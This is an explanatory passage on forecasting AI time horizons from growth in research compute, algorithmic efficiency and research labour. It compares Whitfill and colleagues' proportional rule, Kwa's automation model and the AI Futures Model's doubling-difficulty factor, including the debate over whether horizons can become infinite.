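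Faster research speeds up the growth of algorithmic efficiency but does not change γ. If training compute grows 2.5x a year and efficiency grows 6x, effective compute grows 15x, and with γ at 0.45 the horizon doubles every 207 days. If AI makes algorithmic progress twice as fast, efficiency grows 36x a year, effective compute grows 90x, and the horizon doubles every 125 days. In both cases, a tenfold increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon 2.8-fold.

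An analyst who noticed the faster horizon growth but kept using 15x would calculate a γ of 0.75, or a 5.6-fold gain per tenfold increase in effective compute. The analyst would then expect too much from a larger training run and too little from better algorithms.

In the same example, algorithmic progress is twice as fast as before, but AI does not speed up the growth of training compute, so effective compute grows only 1.7 times as fast. For effective compute to grow 1.9 times as fast, algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.4 times as fast.

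Forecasters expected this pattern. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and skilled generalist forecasters thought growth in physical compute was unlikely to speed up much, and that better post-training was the part of effective compute most likely to accelerate. They put the chance of a threefold acceleration at about 20% even if AI systems came to outperform human researchers on month-long open-ended projects.

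AI-assisted research could sustain growth for longer than the other causes because better models can speed up the work on their successors. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months. It is not confident in this, since its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Experiments still need chips, and a company whose AI systems propose ideas much faster than it can test them will gain little from more ideas.

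## Forecasting the time horizon when compute growth slows

OpenAI's research compute has grown more than threefold a year since 2018, and at some point money, chips or electricity will run short. If horizon growth and compute growth have a stable ratio, one can estimate how much a slowdown would delay longer time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues use this rule:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

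Compute here means research compute, and all growth rates are in orders of magnitude a year.

### Deriving the rule

The derivation starts from the formula for γ, in which horizon growth equals γ times the combined growth of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. To connect efficiency to compute, Whitfill and colleagues use a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−φ) × E^λ

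A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experimental compute. The exponent λ sets how much running more experiments speeds up research. A positive φ means ideas get harder to find, so each further 10% gain in efficiency takes more experimental compute than the last.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^φ. When experimental compute grows quickly, this fraction rises and efficiency grows faster. But faster growth in A also raises the denominator, which holds the fraction down. The growth rate settles where top and bottom grow equally fast:

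growth of efficiency = (λ ÷ φ) × growth of experimental compute

The fraction λ ÷ φ is the return *k* from earlier sections. While compute grows at its past rate, efficiency growth gets halfway to its settled rate within months. In a slowdown, getting halfway would take slightly longer.

If training compute and experimental compute both grow as fast as research compute, substituting this into the first formula gives

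growth of horizon = γ × (1 + *k*) × growth of research compute

With γ at 0.454 and *k* at 0.95, the multiplier is 0.885, so a tenfold increase in research compute lengthens the time horizon about 7.7-fold, or 2.9 doublings.

The forecast itself needs neither number. If γ and *k* are constant, their combined effect is already in the historical ratio, which is about 1 for OpenAI. A wrong estimate of γ therefore does no harm, but a change in γ would. With a ratio of 1, the horizon grows by the same factor each year as research compute:

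| Yearly growth of research compute | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|
| 3.4x (roughly the past rate) | 207 days |
| 2.6x | 265 days |
| 2x | 1 year |
| 1.5x | 1.7 years |
| 1.25x | 3.1 years |

### The forecast from OpenAI's 2025 projection

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast of compute on OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that compute after 2030 would grow as fast as in the projection's last year. On this path, compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and much more slowly afterwards.

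The model then predicts a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need happens after the slowdown begins. At a third of the old pace, growth that would have taken one year takes three, so each year of old-pace growth still needed when the slowdown begins adds two years of delay.

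Slower growth also lengthens the wait between reaching a given time horizon at 50% success and reaching it at 80%. The 50% and 80% trends are roughly parallel, so if growth is steady, the 80% horizon reaches any given length a fixed time after the 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, that lag is about 1.3 years at a doubling time of 207 days and about four years at a third of that pace.

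A simple two-speed calculation roughly reproduces the published delays. Suppose growth falls to a third of its old pace two years before the old trend would have reached one month at 50% success. (Both numbers are chosen to fit.)

| Milestone | Old-pace growth still missing at the slowdown | Delay in the calculation | Delay in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week at 50% | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |
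| One month at 50% | 2.0 years | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| One month at 80% | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 7 years |

A third of the old pace means research compute growing about 1.5x a year instead of 3.4x.

These delays assume that γ stays constant. The Llama and Qwen data contain hints that γ falls as compute grows, so Whitfill and colleagues also made a forecast with the curved fit. In that forecast, the slowdown delays the one-week horizon at 50% success by seven years instead of two. When γ is falling, each doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the last, and after the slowdown additional compute takes longer to arrive. They therefore regard the delays in the main forecast as lower limits if returns diminish and upper limits if returns increase.

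Unlike the main forecast, the seven-year figure depends on a bend estimated from about ten models and on the assumption that training compute is always a tenth of research compute, so it is less certain.

### The forecast compared with 2026

In a more recent forecast, compute growth slows earlier but more gently. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029, in line with Epoch AI's near-term estimates. Growth then slows gradually, from 2x a year in 2030 to 1.25x by 2058.

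The forecast depends heavily on the assumed path of compute growth. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, a one-month horizon (167 working hours) is 6.5 doublings away. If each doubling takes 207 days, the horizon would reach one month around the end of 2028. With 2.6x growth, each doubling would take 265 days, and the horizon would reach one month around the start of 2030. The delay is about one year, compared with four years in the forecast based on OpenAI's projection.

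So far, the horizon has grown much faster than either path implies. If it had doubled every 207 days from o3's 110 minutes, it would have reached about 10 hours in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, has a reported horizon of about a work week, which the old trend would have reached about a year later. That gap of two doublings is large even given how rough the reported figure is.

With a ratio of 1, research compute would have had to grow about 9x a year to produce the observed growth in time horizon. OpenAI's grew roughly 3x in 2025, so the rule underpredicted the horizon in its first year. If the excess came from a one-off gain, such as the introduction of reasoning models, the old ratio still applies but the forecast should start from a higher level. If the ratio itself has risen, the horizon will grow faster than the old ratio implies, even after compute growth slows.

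The date when the horizon reaches one month at 50% success no longer depends much on this choice. A work month is only about two doublings beyond a work week, so the horizon would reach one month in late 2027 at the old pace and in spring 2027 at the recent pace of one doubling every 110 days. Both dates fall before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection.

The dates of harder milestones still depend on whether growth before the slowdown follows the old pace or the recent one. Suppose Astra's 80% horizon is a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, or about 8 hours, and growth falls to a third of its previous pace at the start of 2028. The 80% horizon would then reach one month in about mid-2031 with the old pace, or around the beginning of 2028 with the recent one.

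### Does compute or labour limit progress?

The rule assumes that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more compute. They consider the model accurate only until such a process starts, if it ever does.

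They also sketch a version with human researchers:

growth of efficiency = *k* × (0.33 × growth of experimental compute + 0.67 × growth of research staff)

The 0.95 value for *k* comes from this version, so tenfold research compute gives a 7.7-fold gain only if the number of researchers also grows tenfold. If the number of researchers stays the same, the gain is about 4-fold.

If additional researchers also contribute to horizon growth, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff grew only about 1.6x a year, so additional researchers contributed little of the past growth. If the same lack of investment slowed both compute and hiring, the reduction would be the full 50%.

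But staff numbers leave out the work that AI systems do, and AI already appears to be speeding up research at Anthropic. Suppose AI made total research labour grow 5x a year. Under the same formula, horizon growth would continue at about 54% of its old rate even if compute stopped growing. With staff growing 1.6x a year and no help from AI, it would continue at 16%, and in the version with compute alone, it would stop.

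Davidson and Houlden model software progress after AI has automated AI research, with no additional compute. Better software makes the AI researchers more capable, which can lead to still better software. Whether this loop speeds up depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last. Their median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance of acceleration at about 60%.

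Kwa's model falls between these positions. In it, AI systems take over a share f of research tasks and human researchers concentrate on the rest, which multiplies effective labour by 1 ÷ (1 − f). This factor is 2 at 50% automation and 100 at 99%. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation in 2032, although compute growth slows after 2029.

He gives labour 12% to 35% of the combined weight of labour and compute, far less than the 67% that Whitfill and colleagues cite. Varying this share within his range had little effect on the date, because automation makes labour grow quickly and chip purchases do the same for compute. Much of the automation also happens before compute growth has slowed much. A sharper slowdown before 2030 would be a harder test of the model.

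For the next few years, the proportional rule is probably too pessimistic about a compute slowdown, because it leaves out AI labour's contribution to progress. The size of the error depends on how well labour can replace experiments. The AI Futures Model treats coding labour and experimental compute as slight complements, so extra coding labour helps less and less if compute doesn't grow with it.

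Another criticism, from a reader's comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), is that until AI greatly speeds up research, a straight line over time would predict the horizon better than one over effective compute. The reader gave the example of Moore's law, arguing that progress in computer chips tracked time more closely than it tracked the industry's revenue and investment. If this were also true of time horizons, a moderate slowdown in compute growth would hardly delay them.

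Another commenter cited a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues, which tested whether cumulative production or time better predicted the falling costs of 62 technologies. Cumulative production did slightly better, but the two were close because production usually grew exponentially. AI compute has also grown exponentially so far, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of time. A slowdown in compute growth would be the best test.

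### If each doubling gets easier

The AI Futures Model drops the assumption of a constant γ. It forecasts when an *Automated Coder* will arrive, meaning an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. The AI Futures Project first expresses the historical trend in time horizon as a function of effective compute instead of date. It then extends the trend to the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, which gives the effective compute required. Finally, a simulation of compute, staff and automation estimates when a developer will reach that much effective compute.

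The extension depends on a parameter called the *doubling difficulty growth factor*. If it is 1, every doubling of the horizon takes the same number of orders of magnitude of effective compute, and γ is constant. If it is 0.9, each doubling takes 10% fewer than the one before. The required amounts then shrink like a geometric series, so even infinitely many doublings add up to a finite total:

total = (orders of magnitude for the first doubling) ÷ (1 − factor)

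With γ starting at 0.454, the time horizon first doubles after effective compute grows by 0.66 orders of magnitude. If each later doubling takes 0.9 times as many orders of magnitude as the one before, the horizon would become infinite after effective compute grows by 6.6 orders of magnitude in total.

The parameter matters so much because the target is many doublings away. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, sets the time horizon required for an Automated Coder at about 125 years. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes, which is 19 doublings short of that, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year. The table shows a simplified calculation in which effective compute grows at a constant rate.

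| Difficulty factor | Orders of magnitude needed | Years at 15x a year | Years at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 | 10.7 | 20.9 |
| 0.99 | 11.5 | 9.8 | 19.1 |
| 0.95 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 13.7 |
| 0.9 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 9.5 |

Slower compute growth widens the gap between the first and last rows from about 6 years to about 11.

The full model is just as sensitive. According to METR, changing the difficulty factor alone can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. When one of the model's developers raised the factor to 0.99 and kept the other defaults, the model gave January 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, another developer, found that a constant γ delayed his own date by five years, to 2034. Also using the recent doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030, so the choice of trend mattered almost as much to his forecast as the difficulty factor.

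### The argument for an infinite horizon

The developers prefer a factor below 1 because they expect the horizon to become infinite at some date, which could never happen with a constant γ.

In a discussion with a reader of the AI Futures Project's post, Kokotajlo supported this with a toy model. Suppose an AI starts a task with an advantage over a human but makes slower progress per hour. The AI is the better choice for short tasks and the human for long ones, and the two are equal at

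crossover time = head start ÷ (human speed − AI speed)

If the AI's head start is worth 10 hours of human progress and it works at half the human's speed, the crossover comes at 20 hours. At 90% of the human's speed, the crossover comes at 100 hours, and at 99%, it comes at 1,000. Once the AI is as fast as the human, there is no crossover. Steady improvements in speed therefore lengthen the horizon by larger and larger factors.

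The reader, a physicist, objected that any real system is finite and so must have a finite horizon. Chess programs, for example, are far better than any human, but they don't solve infinitely long puzzles. The reader also argued that an AI could be superhuman at coding well before its horizon reached 100 years, perhaps at one month with 80% reliability. The exponential trend could then continue past that point. The reader added that performance flattens with more time for both people and AI systems, instead of rising in a straight line. Kokotajlo agreed that it flattens but said curved lines lead to the same qualitative result.

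Much of this disagreement comes from two definitions of the horizon. Kokotajlo defines it as the task length beyond which hiring a human is the better choice, so it becomes infinite when AI is better at every length. The argument for an infinite horizon is much weaker under METR's definition, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, because an agent could fail most century-long tasks and still do better than people, who would fail even more of them.

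Kokotajlo accepts that it is also reasonable to assume a constant γ with a lower requirement for the Automated Coder, and users can choose those settings in the model. A lower requirement makes the difficulty factor less important. If a time horizon of one month at 80% success were enough, the target would be 8.5 doublings from Claude Opus 4.5 instead of 19.

The data don't strongly favour a factor below 1. Such a factor would produce faster growth like that seen since 2024, but Kokotajlo leaned against that explanation in December 2025 because progress on other benchmarks had also sped up and developers had just scaled up reinforcement learning. The bend in the Llama and Qwen data, if real, implies a factor above 1.

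Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine this parameter. His simpler model instead uses estimates of how much research AI already automates, but these are rough too. More horizon data would help only slowly. If the parameter is 0.9 rather than 1, the next four doublings need 14% fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute, and estimates of algorithmic efficiency are far too uncertain to detect a difference that small.
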